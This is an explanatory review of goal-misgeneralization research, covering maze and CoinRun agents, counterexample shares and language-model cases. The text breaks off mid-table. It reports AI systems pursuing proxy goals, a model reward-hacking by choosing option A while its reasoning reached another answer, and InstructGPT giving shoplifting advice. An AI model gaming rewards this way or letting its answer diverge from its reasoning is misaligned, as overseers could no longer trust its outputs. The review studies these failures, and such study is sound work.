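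In three small games, including the icy maze and Key2Door, agents trained on advantages did well when Suau forced them off their usual paths, while agents trained on returns did poorly. Many versions of PPO rescale the advantages within each batch of data, and this removed the benefit. Suau suspects this rescaling is why the earlier PPO agents failed even though they trained on advantages. The three games were designed to expose policy confounding, and Suau draws no conclusion about more complex ones. The method also needs some counterexamples, since no weighting can increase the effect of a visit that never happens.

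Policy confounding doesn't always involve a wrong goal. The agent in the icy maze may be trying to reach the matching goal but have a bad way of telling which one that is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a similar distinction between shortcut policies and shortcut reward functions, and say that goal misgeneralization emphasizes the latter. However, an agent that pursued a proxy goal could also lose its counterexamples by settling into paths on which the two goals agree.

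### The same levels, but more experience

An agent can become skilled in an environment without experiencing most of the useful situations in it. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023), agents took over a simulated robot in the middle of another agent's successful run. With a humanoid robot, agents trained with PPO failed 3.9% of the time in ordinary tests but 81.6% of the time when they took over from other PPO agents, although those other agents could almost always carry on from the same positions. With a four-legged robot, which is easier to balance, the takeover failure rate was only 3.5%. The failures were mostly falls, so they show a lack of competence rather than a wrong goal.

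Lan and colleagues then trained agents with another method, SAC, and started some episodes from situations the agents had reached earlier in training. This reduced failures after a takeover by more than two-thirds in most settings, without changing the robot or its surroundings.

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, call a state reachable if some policy has a chance of encountering it during training. This definition helps to separate the states that are available from those the agent experiences. In their example, an agent must get to the centre of a cross-shaped grid. In each of four training levels, the agent starts at the end of a different arm and the background has a different colour. On the shortest paths, the colour alone determines the correct move. But the agent can also move from the end of one arm to the next,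 so across all the reachable states the colour does not predict the correct move.

Agents trained with PPO solved all four levels but failed when the background was a new colour. Weltevrede and colleagues then added a period of exploration to the start of each episode and trained the agent only on what it did afterwards. These agents handled the new colour. The four levels were the same in both experiments, so the agents improved because they experienced more of what those levels already contained. Other training methods find counterexamples by changing the levels.

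### Counterexamples that come late or stop coming

An agent may already have a well-established goal when it first meets a counterexample. Brown and Young's two-stage agents continued to value the features of their first object even when the second object shared none of them. This suggests that early goals can last, but it doesn't show how well late counterexamples would correct them, because the second-stage mazes in that analysis contained only the new object and the agents lost nothing by continuing to value the old one. The tree-chopping agent did change its behaviour, but only after losing a great deal of reward.

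An agent that has learned the intended goal may also stop encountering counterexamples. Once the tree-chopping agent kept at least six trees standing in most copies, it rarely experienced what happens when only one or two are left. Shah and colleagues don't report a relapse, but the icy maze shows that an agent can forget what it learned if it no longer needs it on its usual path. A lack of counterexamples late in training is therefore hard to interpret without earlier records, because the agent may never have encountered any, or it may have learned from them and now avoid the situations where they occur.

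## How common must counterexamples be?

In CoinRun, a small share of counterexamples greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with different shares of levels in which the coin was randomly placed, then tested them all on levels where it was always randomly placed. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was much less likely to run past the coin to the end of the level, and larger shares reduced the failure further. One reader of an early version of the results estimated from the chart that 2% had cut the failure rate to about a third.

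Two percent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels. If the agent spent equal time in every level, it spent 4 million of its 200 million training steps in those 2,000. Some of these levels provided no evidence against the proxy, because the coin lay on the agent's route to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues also recorded how often each agent died or got stuck in its training levels. In the early results, this happened more often when more of the coins were randomly placed, perhaps because the agent had a harder task to learn in the same number of steps. An agent that dies before the end doesn't count as having misgeneralized its goal. If deaths rose in the test levels too, they could explain part of the improvement, although Langosco and colleagues attribute it to agents learning to pursue the coin.

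### When the proxy is good enough

Training rarely finds the best possible policy. Let ε (epsilon) be the tolerance of a training process, the largest amount by which the final policy's average return in training may fall short of the best possible. As before, α and β are the shares of distinguishing levels in training and deployment, C is the loss that a level must exceed to count as distinguishing, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no greater than ε, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than β × C there.

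The proof constructs such a policy level by level:

1. In each distinguishing level, the policy copies a perfect proxy-seeker that loses more than C. By definition, every distinguishing level has one.
2. In every other level, it copies any perfect proxy-seeker. By definition, that behaviour is also best for the intended goal, so the policy loses nothing.
3. The policy therefore loses at most α on average in training, which is within the tolerance, and more than β × C in deployment.

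The construction works because the agent can see which level it is in, so one policy can combine a different behaviour for each level.

Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 0.02. The proxy-seeking policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, which is within the tolerance. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and C is 0.5, the same policy loses more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average in deployment.

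The theorem shows that goal misgeneralization is possible under these conditions, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that it doesn't model inductive bias. A policy that always pursues the intended goal is also within the tolerance, and training may produce that policy instead. In the maze with the cheese and the dish, it mostly did when only one channel marked the dish, even though counterexamples were rare.

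The condition that α is no greater than ε also assumes the worst case, that the proxy-seeker loses all its return in every distinguishing level. If it loses a fraction L on average in those levels, it stays within the tolerance whenever α × L is at most ε. A mouse that sits in the corner loses nearly everything when the cheese is elsewhere, so L is close to 1 and the mouse passes only if the share of counterexamples is at most about ε. A mouse that collects its keys too early may lose only half a percent of its return, so it would pass with a tolerance of 0.02 even if every training level were a counterexample.

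This arithmetic also gives a limit on how badly a policy can fail. A policy within the tolerance loses at most ε on average over all training levels, so it loses at most ε/α on average over the distinguishing ones. With a tolerance of 0.02, the limit gives no protection if distinguishing levels make up 2% or less of training, since it is then 1 or more. At 4% the limit is 0.5, and at 10% it is 0.2, so a policy could still fail completely in one in five distinguishing levels. The limit applies in deployment only if the distinguishing levels there resemble those in training.

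Designers seldom know the tolerance. They can measure it after training if they can calculate the best possible return, but that is feasible only in small environments. A high average return doesn't rule out complete failure on rare levels, because a shortfall of 0.01 could come from slightly clumsy movement in every level or from complete failure in one level in a hundred.

### Why zero is different

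If α is 0, the theorem applies even when ε is 0, so a perfectly trained agent may still pursue the proxy. A better optimizer might happen to produce an agent that pursues the intended goal, but it can't guarantee this.

If α is above 0, perfect training rules out any policy that loses reward in a level it might encounter, however rare that level is, because the loss lowers the policy's average return below the best possible. Perfect training therefore rules out a proxy-seeker at α = 0.00001 but not at α = 0. Real training may not distinguish between the two. With a tolerance of 0.02, a proxy-seeker passes easily at either value.

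Even perfect training guarantees the right behaviour only in levels that could appear in training. A mouse that has seen cheese in the corner and in one other square has had counterexamples to the corner goal. But it could still get full reward in training by going to whichever of those two squares held the cheese, and then ignore cheese placed anywhere else after training.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, also treats the complete absence of counterexamples as a separate and harder problem. In one of its training sets, the classifier must judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background indicates the correct answer in 98% of the images. The other 2% are counterexamples. Another set contains medical images whose staining differs between hospitals. The paper removes all the counterexamples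 from this set and calls this the "harder setting".

### Ordinary training in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how many counterexamples ordinary training needs, using the tasks with the cheese in the corner, the cheese on a dish, and the keys and chests. For each task, they wrote one program that generates ordinary levels and another that generates mostly distinguishing ones, then trained agents on fixed mixtures of the two, a method called domain randomization. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.00001 to 0.1, and also trained agents with shares of 0 and 1 for comparison.

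Training on the two cheese tasks lasted 200 million steps. The agent played 256 new levels in each round of training, or about 1.56 million in all, so the shares correspond to the following numbers of counterexamples:

| Share of distinguishing levels | Number in 200 million steps | Average number per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 0.0001 | 160 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 1,600 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 16,000 | 3 |
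| 0.1 | 160,000 | 26 |

At a share of 0.001, about three-quarters of rounds contain no counterexample. Training on keys and chests ran for 400 million steps, so the numbers in the middle column double for that environment.

After training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured each agent's average return on 256 distinguishing levels. In the corner task and in keys and chests, ordinary training led to goal misgeneralization until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, about 1% was enough to prevent it. They tested shares spanning several orders of magnitude, so these thresholds are approximate.

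In the corner task, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of the levels meant to be distinguishing, so a nominal 10% share of distinguishing levels was really about 9%. Some test levels are blocked in the same way, so no agent can collect the cheese in all of them, and the agents trained entirely on distinguishing levels give a better idea of the highest achievable return.

A low return on the distinguishing levels could also mean that the agent was incompetent, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the agents on ordinary levels. Agents in both cheese tasks earned high returns there, whatever share of distinguishing levels they had trained on. The researchers also scored the agents on the proxy goal in the distinguishing levels. Agents that earned little from the cheese did well on the proxy, so they could still find their way to the corner or the dish. Their poor returns were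 therefore mostly due to pursuing the wrong goal.

The keys-and-chests agents also did well on ordinary levels, except for those trained only on distinguishing levels. Those agents had never seen a maze with few keys and many chests, and they earned lower returns in such mazes. Replacing all the ordinary levels with counterexamples can therefore make an agent worse at situations it would otherwise handle.

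Abdel Sadek and colleagues also took one trained agent from each setting of the corner task and tested them all in the same maze, with the cheese in each of 122 positions. The agents trained with higher shares generally reached the cheese in more positions. Some agents had blind spots where they failed to get the cheese, although they reached it elsewhere. An agent can therefore be partway between the two goals, and its average return doesn't show where it fails.

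They don't explain why the dish task needed fewer counterexamples than the corner task. One possible reason is that the dish appears in a different place in each level, so a dish-seeking mouse has already learned to find a marked square anywhere in the maze and only has to switch to a different mark. A mouse that has nearly always gone to the same corner has had less practice at reaching other places, so it may need more counterexamples.

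### Why 2% and 10% can both be right

The corner task seems to need about five times the share of counterexamples that greatly improved CoinRun. The two experiments have much in common. Both used the training method PPO, 200 million steps, a discount of 0.999 and a similar kind of network without memory. But they also differed in ways that could easily change the required share:

| | CoinRun | Cheese in the corner |
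|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 100,000, used repeatedly | About 1.56 million, new in each round |
| What the agent sees | Pixels | True-or-false grids |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Main measure of failure | How often the agent misses the coin and reaches the end | Average return when the cheese is at a random place |

The learning rate controls how far each update changes the network. The CoinRun agent's rate was ten times higher, so it may have learned more from each counterexample, though other settings differed too. It could also train on the same 2,000 counterexample levels many times.

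The layout of the games may also matter. CoinRun levels run from left to right, so an agent that heads for the end passes near many of the randomly placed coins and sometimes touches one by accident. Training can reinforce each of these successful episodes. In the maze, the cheese may be in the opposite direction from the corner, so a mouse that heads for the corner is less likely to find it.

The 2% and 10% figures also describe different results. Langosco and colleagues found that 2% greatly improved the agent's behaviour and that more helped further, so some goal misgeneralization remained at 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this result more strongly, saying that 2% prevented the failure. They also note that Langosco and colleagues didn't try smaller shares, so 1% might have produced a large improvement too. In the corner task, ordinary training stopped failing at roughly 10%.

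The percentage of counterexamples needed therefore depends on the task. It differed by a factor of ten between the corner and dish tasks, even though they used the same training method and nearly the same maze.

### Training for longer

Even when the share of counterexamples is fixed, an agent sees more of them if it trains for longer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether this helps in the dish task by continuing ordinary training to 1.5 billion steps, with three runs for each share. When 0.1% of levels were counterexamples, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps. At lower shares, further training helped less and less. Even after 1.5 billion steps, those agents were less robust than agents trained for only 200 million steps with most of the alternative methods, which replay levels where the agent lost the most reward.

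The improvement fits the theorem, since longer training should bring the policy closer to optimal and so reduce ε. But an agent that is still improving at 200 million steps might look as though it has settled on the wrong goal. Testing the agent then would measure its behaviour correctly, but wouldn't show whether the share of counterexamples was too low or the training too short.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, followed this process more closely in a simplified corner task. Their mouse moves around an 11-by-11 grid with no inner walls. There are only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so they could calculate the agent's exact regret at any point in training. They put the cheese at a random place in 40%, 50%, 60% or 70% of levels and in the top left corner in the rest. For each percentage, they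 tried three discount factors, with 14 or 15 runs per combination.

In a representative run with 60% random cheese, the agent went through three stages. At first it moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then learned to take a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if possible. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese. Regret stayed almost level within each stage and dropped quickly between them.

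Stopping training early enough would have produced a corner-seeking mouse even though most of its levels had been counterexamples. The share of counterexamples affected which stages appeared. With a discount factor of 0.99 and randomly placed cheese in 60% or 70% of levels, the agents went directly from moving up and left to seeking the cheese, skipping the middle stage. The experiment shows that an agent can pursue a proxy goal before it learns the intended one. It doesn't show how few counterexamples an agent needs, because these shares are far above Abdel Sadek and colleagues' 10%.

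### Does the share matter, or the number?

Elliott and colleagues explain the stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity. They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, which is lower when a larger region of the network's parameter settings gives nearly the same return. In runs with 60% random cheese and a discount factor of 0.98, the average coefficient was about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

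Their theory describes an idealized learner that starts with many possible policies and shifts its preference among them as it gathers experience. A simple policy with higher regret can be preferred at first. A more complex policy with lower regret overtakes it after about n episodes, where

n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

and log is the natural logarithm. If a corner-seeking policy loses L on average in each counterexample and nothing in other levels, the difference in regret is α × L. Suppose the difference in complexity is 200, close to the difference between the second and third stages, and L is 0.5. The formula then gives:

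| Share of counterexamples | Episodes before the cheese-seeker is preferred | Counterexamples among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43,000 | 4,300 |
| 0.01 | 527,000 | 5,300 |
| 0.001 | 6.3 million | 6,300 |
| 0 | Never | 0 |

When counterexamples become a hundred times rarer, the learner needs about 150 times as many episodes but only about one and a half times as many counterexamples. If real training behaved like this, the total number of counterexamples would matter much more than their share, as long as training lasted long enough. In the formula, the number needed rises with the extra complexity of the intended goal and falls with the loss that each counterexample causes, so it can vary between tasks.

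The long runs on the dish task roughly fit this idea. An agent trained with a 0.1% share of counterexamples sees about 12,000 of them in 1.5 billion steps, close to the 16,000 that an agent with a 1% share sees in 200 million steps. Both agents learned to pursue the cheese. At a 0.01% share, 1.5 billion steps contain only about 1,200 counterexamples, fewer than the 1,600 that were too few at a 0.1% share after 200 million steps. However, this comparison covers only one task and three runs per share. A better test would fix the number of counterexamples and vary the number of ordinary levels.

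The share of counterexamples may matter too, because PPO discards each round's data after using it, whereas the idealized learner keeps all its past experience. When most rounds contain no counterexample, updates from ordinary levels might undo part of what the agent learned from the last counterexample, much as the agents in the icy maze stopped using a signal they no longer needed. Elliott and colleagues also say that nobody has yet worked out how closely ordinary training follows their idealized learner.

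The timing of counterexamples could also matter. The experiments with fixed mixtures spread counterexamples throughout training, so the agent could encounter them before it had settled on a goal. Brown and Young found that early goals held back later ones in their two-stage agents. They compare this to gradient starvation, in which features a network already relies on suppress the learning of others. Those agents never trained on a changing mixture of levels, but the result suggests that 2,000 counterexamples at the start of training could have more effect than the same 2,000 at the end.

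## Does it matter which counterexamples training contains?

The counterexamples in those experiments put the coin or the cheese at random places throughout the level. But designers may only think of counterexamples that resemble the usual case, with the coin a little short of the end or the cheese a few squares from the corner. An agent might learn from these to find the coin or the cheese wherever it is, or it might learn only that the object can be anywhere near its usual spot.

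### Coins near the end of the level

Shah and colleagues modified CoinRun to control how far along the level the coin appeared. They picked a starting point, such as 80% of the way along, and placed each coin at random between there and the right-hand end, in steps of 10%. The coin then dropped until it landed on something solid. They could use different ranges for training and testing. For each training range, they trained agents with ten random seeds, kept the best version of each agent from its training run, and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

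Agents trained with coins only in the last 20% of the level also collected coins placed anywhere in the level. Shah and colleagues conclude that even mild variety in the coin's position is enough to produce the intended goal.

Most of these training levels were counterexamples, since the coin was usually short of the end. Counterexamples were therefore more common than in the experiment that placed the coin randomly in 2% of levels, but the coin appeared only in a small part of the level rather than anywhere in it.

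The test was also fairly easy to pass. The coin was always ahead of the agent, so an agent that ran right and picked up any coin it saw would do well. It would have learned something about coins, but it would never have had to choose between the coin and the end of the level. To force that choice, experimenters would have to start the agent in the middle of the level with the coin behind it.

### Cheese near the corner

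In the maze, the cheese and the corner are often in different directions, so the mouse has to choose between them. Langosco and colleagues trained mice with the cheese at a random place inside a square region in the top right corner. They varied the region's width from 1 to 16 and tested each mouse with the cheese anywhere in the maze. The mice did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising.

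A shortage of counterexamples can't explain the result. If the region is five squares wide and about half of its 25 squares are open, the cheese is in the corner square in only about 8% of levels. Nearly all the other levels are distinguishing for the proxy "go to the corner and stay there", so alpha is around 0.9, far above the 0.1 that prevented the failure in the later corner task.

With the smallest regions, many of these counterexamples provide little evidence against the proxy. The mazes have no loops, so a mouse that heads for the corner will collect cheese in a square next to it either on the way or one step after reaching the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined 15 of these mice and reports that the two trained with regions one and two squares wide never pursued cheese outside the top right 5-by-5 area.

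### A mouse with more than one goal

Mini and colleagues mainly studied the mouse trained with a 5-by-5 region. They ran it in 10,000 random mazes and looked in each for a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. They discarded mazes without one and mazes with the cheese inside the 5-by-5 region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these.

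This mouse had therefore learned a good deal from nearby counterexamples about finding cheese in places where it had never seen any. But the mazes vary in size, and in the smaller ones cheese outside the region is still close to it, so the success rate in large mazes may well have been lower.

Mini and colleagues then tried to predict from the maze whether the mouse would reach the cheese. They tested 11 measurements and settled on three whose effects were stable:

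- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these three variables was larger. Together they predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

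The third measurement is odd because if the mouse's only goal were to reach the cheese quickly, its choices would depend on the number of steps, not the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that cheese attracts the mouse more when it looks close, even though the mouse's input shows the whole maze.

Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis for the mice trained with regions 3 to 15 squares wide, using about 550 mazes for each. In all 13 cases, the mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was further from the corner, so location still had some effect even with a region 15 squares wide. They warn against relying on the size of the estimated effects, so the analysis doesn't show how strong that effect was.

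### Does the network detect the distant cheese?

Mini and colleagues examined the mouse's 3.5-million-parameter network to see whether the mouse might ignore distant cheese because the network fails to detect cheese in unfamiliar places. About halfway through, the network computes 128 grids of numbers, called channels. In 11 of them, high values marked the position of the cheese.

To test what these channels do, the researchers replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to affect the mouse mainly by indicating where the cheese is. The difference was smaller (1.26% against 0.88%) on a second measure, which averaged the change in the mouse's choices over every open square.

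When the replacement values came from a maze with cheese near the top right, the mouse tended to go to that position, but it usually went to the top right even when the values came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right. Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse by setting one of the 32,768 values in these grids to +5.5. The mouse then often ignored the real cheese and walked to the matching place in the maze, but this worked less well for places far from its path to the corner.

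These results suggest that the network can detect distant cheese and still send the mouse to the corner. They aren't conclusive, because moving the real cheese redirected the mouse better than any edit to the channels did. The network must have other ways of tracking cheese that Mini and colleagues didn't find.

They could also weaken one goal without removing the other. They recorded how the network's activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted that difference as the mouse moved. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese and headed towards the top right. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

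### Rare counterexamples in a small area

Abdel Sadek and colleagues combined the two difficulties in their own version of the corner task. They confined the cheese in the counterexamples to a square region around the corner. They varied the width of this region and tested the mice with the cheese anywhere in the maze.

Ordinary training gave low returns at every width of the region, so the location of the counterexamples can't be the whole explanation. They may have been too rare for ordinary training to learn from. Some methods that replay high-regret levels produced mice that found the cheese, even with the same restricted supply of counterexamples. Counterexamples near the corner can therefore be enough in this maze if the agent trains on them often.

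Mice can have blind spots even when the counterexamples are spread over the whole maze. The ones that Abdel Sadek and colleagues found were in mice whose counterexamples could have the cheese on any open square. If 0.1% of levels are counterexamples, training contains only about nine for each of the maze's 169 squares. The walls and the mouse's starting point also differ each time, so the mouse has to generalize from a few examples even when the cheese is on a square where it has seen cheese before.

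The evidence for particular blind spots is fairly rough, since each mouse had only 512 steps of testing per cheese position. A mouse that never finds the cheese uses 128 steps per episode, so a complete failure at one position may represent only four episodes. Another mouse with the same training could also have different blind spots.

### Why coins and cheese may differ

One possible explanation for the mice's behaviour is that a slightly different proxy can fit the nearby counterexamples. Suppose a mouse starts 12 steps from the corner and the discount is 0.999 per step. In one level the cheese is 3 steps from the corner and 11 from the mouse, off the direct route to the corner. In another it is far from the corner and 5 steps from the mouse. Four rules would earn the following returns:

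| Rule | Cheese near the corner | Cheese far from the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 0.990 | 0.996 |
| Go to the corner and stay there | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the corner, then fetch the cheese if it is nearby | 0.986 | 0 |
| Go to the cheese if it is near the corner, otherwise go to the corner | 0.990 | 0 |

The nearby cheese is strong evidence against staying in the corner. But a mouse that goes to the corner first and then fetches the cheese loses only 0.004, and a mouse that follows the last rule loses nothing. If every counterexample has the cheese near the corner, the last rule and the intended goal remain fully confounded in training. Separating them requires counterexamples with the cheese far from the corner.

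The mouse that Mini and colleagues studied behaved roughly as the last rule describes, but its attraction to cheese weakened with distance from the corner instead of stopping at the edge of the training region.

But the same reasoning applies to CoinRun. An agent that took coins only in the last 20% of the level, and otherwise ran to the end, would have lost no reward in training. Shah and colleagues' agents didn't learn that rule, and the reward can't explain why. The reason must lie in how the agents learn or in the test itself. There are at least three possible explanations, and these experiments don't distinguish between them.

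The first candidate is what the agent sees. CoinRun's picture scrolls as the agent moves, so a coin near the end looks much like a coin in the middle, and the agent would have to keep track of its progress to treat them differently. The mouse sees the whole maze in a fixed frame, so it can easily learn a rule that depends on location. The second is that the coin is always ahead of the agent, so the agent can collect it without giving up its habit of running right. The third is that Shah and colleagues' agents had memory and trained on about a thousand times as many levels as the mice.

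Experimenters could test the first candidate by training mice with the picture centred on the mouse and the cheese confined to the same small region. If location is so easy to use because the frame is fixed, these mice should pursue distant cheese more often. The view would have to be wide enough to show the cheese from the decision square, because otherwise a mouse that went the wrong way might only be searching for the cheese.

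## Can language-model examples be sorted the same way?

In a game such as CoinRun, we can tell what training could contain from the program that generates the levels. Language models have no such program. They first learn to predict a huge amount of text (pretraining), and then their developers train them further on smaller datasets, which they often keep private. We can still check any one stage for counterexamples if we know what data it used.

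Some training stages involve no reward. In supervised fine-tuning, for instance, a model learns to reproduce responses its developers supply, so a counterexample is a training example where the supplied response differs from the one the proxy goal would produce.

### Ten sums with two unknowns

One of Shah and colleagues' cases involves neither reinforcement learning nor fine-tuning. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten example dialogues. In each, a user asks a computer to evaluate an expression such as q + f, and the computer asks for the value of each letter and then gives the answer. Gopher had to continue the pattern with a new expression. Its weights stayed the same, so the prompt was its only training for this task.

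Each of the ten expressions had two unknowns. Shah and colleagues then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. Gopher handled one and three unknowns correctly, but it generated needless questions when there were no unknowns. Given 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" and gave the answer 8 only after the user replied that 6 was 6.

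The intended goal is to evaluate the expression with as few questions as possible, and the proxy is to ask at least one question before answering. An expression with two unknowns requires two questions under either goal, so the dialogues were fully confounded. They were also consistent with "always ask two questions", but Gopher didn't learn that rule, since it asked only one question when there was one unknown. Which proxy it learned depended on its inductive bias, which here includes what it learned in pretraining.

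### Does an instruction count as a counterexample?

The prompt also included a written instruction describing a computer that can evaluate expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and gives the result once it has the value of every variable. Gopher therefore had the information it needed to answer 6 + 2 immediately.

The instruction still isn't a counterexample, because it isn't a situation in which pursuing the proxy does worse. A model that always asks a question first would reproduce all ten dialogues. An eleventh dialogue, in which the user asks for 6 + 2 and the computer answers 8 without asking anything, would be a counterexample. Gopher's failure is a good reason to distinguish instructions from counterexamples, since it followed the pattern in the examples despite having a correct description of the task.

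Instructions can affect what a model learns, though. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance tended to have higher ratings. The test data reversed this correlation, so a model that relied on it would do badly. In some runs, the training prompts included an instruction to give reviews mentioning ambiance a higher score. Models trained with such instructions relied less on ambiance at test, and the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the correlation.

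The instruction was to use the proxy, so it didn't supply a counterexample. One plausible explanation is that the model could fit the ratings by following the instruction, which left less pressure to learn the shortcut as a habit. We should therefore record each case's instructions separately from its share of counterexamples.

### InstructGPT and the missing records

OpenAI trained InstructGPT by reinforcement learning from human preferences. Human labellers compared different answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answers they preferred. OpenAI then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI wanted InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice.

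Shah and colleagues call InstructGPT's harmful answers only a "possible example" of goal misgeneralization. They speculate that InstructGPT trained mostly on innocuous requests, for which an informative answer was also harmless. However, OpenAI had told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, so the labellers may have preferred shoplifting advice to a refusal. One InstructGPT author guessed that the rewards for such answers were noisy, because some labellers preferred the harmful answer and others didn't.

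The classification depends on what the training records would show:

| Harmful requests in training | Classification |
|---|---|
| None | Goal misgeneralization without counterexamples |
| A few, and labellers preferred refusals | Goal misgeneralization despite counterexamples |
| Some, and labellers preferred detailed answers | Wrong reward, so not goal misgeneralization |
| Some, and labellers disagreed | Depends on which answer earned more on average |

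In the last case, a small change in labellers' opinions could change the classification. If 60% of labellers preferred a refusal, a reward model that learned the average preference would score refusals slightly higher, and each harmful request would be a weak counterexample. If 60% preferred the advice, training on the same requests would reward the proxy.

The classification also depends on which answers the labellers saw. If they had to choose between two sets of shoplifting tips, their choice wouldn't show whether they would have preferred a refusal. To classify the case, we would need the requests, the answers on offer and the labellers' choices, none of which outsiders have.

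Even those records might not be enough, because the language model's reward came from the reward model. If the labellers saw no harmful requests, their feedback could have been correct while the reward model gave high scores to harmful answers. We would then have to decide whether "the reward" means the labellers' judgements or the reward model's scores.

### A model with public training data

Outsiders can investigate Tülu 3 because the research institute Ai2, which developed it, has published the data used after pretraining. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several of the model's odd habits to that data. For example, when a user asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 replied that Franklin did not invent it. The fine-tuning data included about 250 questions of the same form with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane,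 each paired with a response that corrected the mistake.

Those 250 questions are fully confounded for the goals "correct false claims" and "deny any invention in a question of this form". But the full dataset has about 940,000 prompts, and any question about a true invention among them could be a counterexample. Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of questions about true and false inventions. Adding true ones with correct answers or removing false ones made the models deny true inventions less often. The models still rejected false inventions more than 90% of the time.

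The 250 questions belonged to a set of about 11,000 prompts that taught the model to push back against users. Models trained without the rest of that set also denied true inventions less often. The effect of a group of examples can therefore depend on other data in the same training run.

In another example, Tülu 3 sometimes writes unnecessary code when a request uses very formal words such as "elucidate". That word appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. Searching the other 300 or so for formal requests that didn't call for code could help estimate the share of counterexamples.

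These cases come from supervised fine-tuning, but Tülu 3 later went through reinforcement learning. Murray and colleagues found that later training strengthened some habits and weakened others, but generally didn't remove them.

### When the right answer is always A

The closest language-model equivalent of CoinRun comes from Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school maths problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train ten models on 1,266 of them. The correct answer was always option A in one version of training and in a random position in the other. Both versions rewarded the model for choosing the correct option and using the right format, but not for its reasoning.

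The proxy "choose A" gives the right answer to every question in the first version, so that version has no counterexamples. About three-quarters of the questions in the second version are counterexamples, because "choose A" gets them wrong.

Mishra and colleagues tested the models on 135 new questions with the options in random positions. After training with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered about 67% of the questions correctly and chose A 33% of the time. After training where A was always correct, its accuracy was 26%, about what guessing would give, and it chose A 99% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 82% after training with shuffled options and 31% after training where A was always correct. But the larger Qwen models remained accurate even when A had always been correct in training.

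Some models worked out the right answer but still chose A. For example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated a price difference of $2, which was option D, and then selected A. A language-model judge found such mismatches in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's test answers, compared with 6% after shuffled training. A stricter check, which looked only for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, put these rates at 19% and 0%. These mismatches are good evidence of goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition, because the model could evidently do the maths. When the reasoning was also wrong, the model may simply have become less competent.

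Mishra and colleagues then gave the models trained on option A another 200 training steps with shuffled options. Some recovered, while others kept choosing A too often. Two runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A for about 84% of 50 questions on other subjects, such as biology and formal logic. This suggests that late counterexamples may correct a model only partly. The experiment doesn't show how many counterexamples would have prevented the problem, because it didn't test any counterexample shares between 0 and 0.75.

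### 164 counterexamples among 8,192 examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested a much smaller share. They invented a shipping business in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. The clerk can either choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter, whose rules are based on things like a crew's skill and how recently it worked, but never its price.

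The researchers fine-tuned models on 8,192 examples of these decisions. In the fully confounded version, the charter and the lowest price always pointed to the same crew. In other versions, the two motives led to different crews in 164 examples (2%), and the supplied responses consistently favoured one motive. Before fine-tuning, in a stage called midtraining, the researchers had trained the models on documents about clerks who follow the charter, documents about clerks who maximize profit, or unrelated text.

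The test used decisions where the two motives conflicted. For GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters that had read 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in midtraining, the results were as follows. Each cell gives the percentage of charter choices, then the percentage of cheapest-crew choices:

| Midtraining documents | No separating examples | 2% favour the charter | 2% favour the cheapest crew |
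|---|---|---|---|
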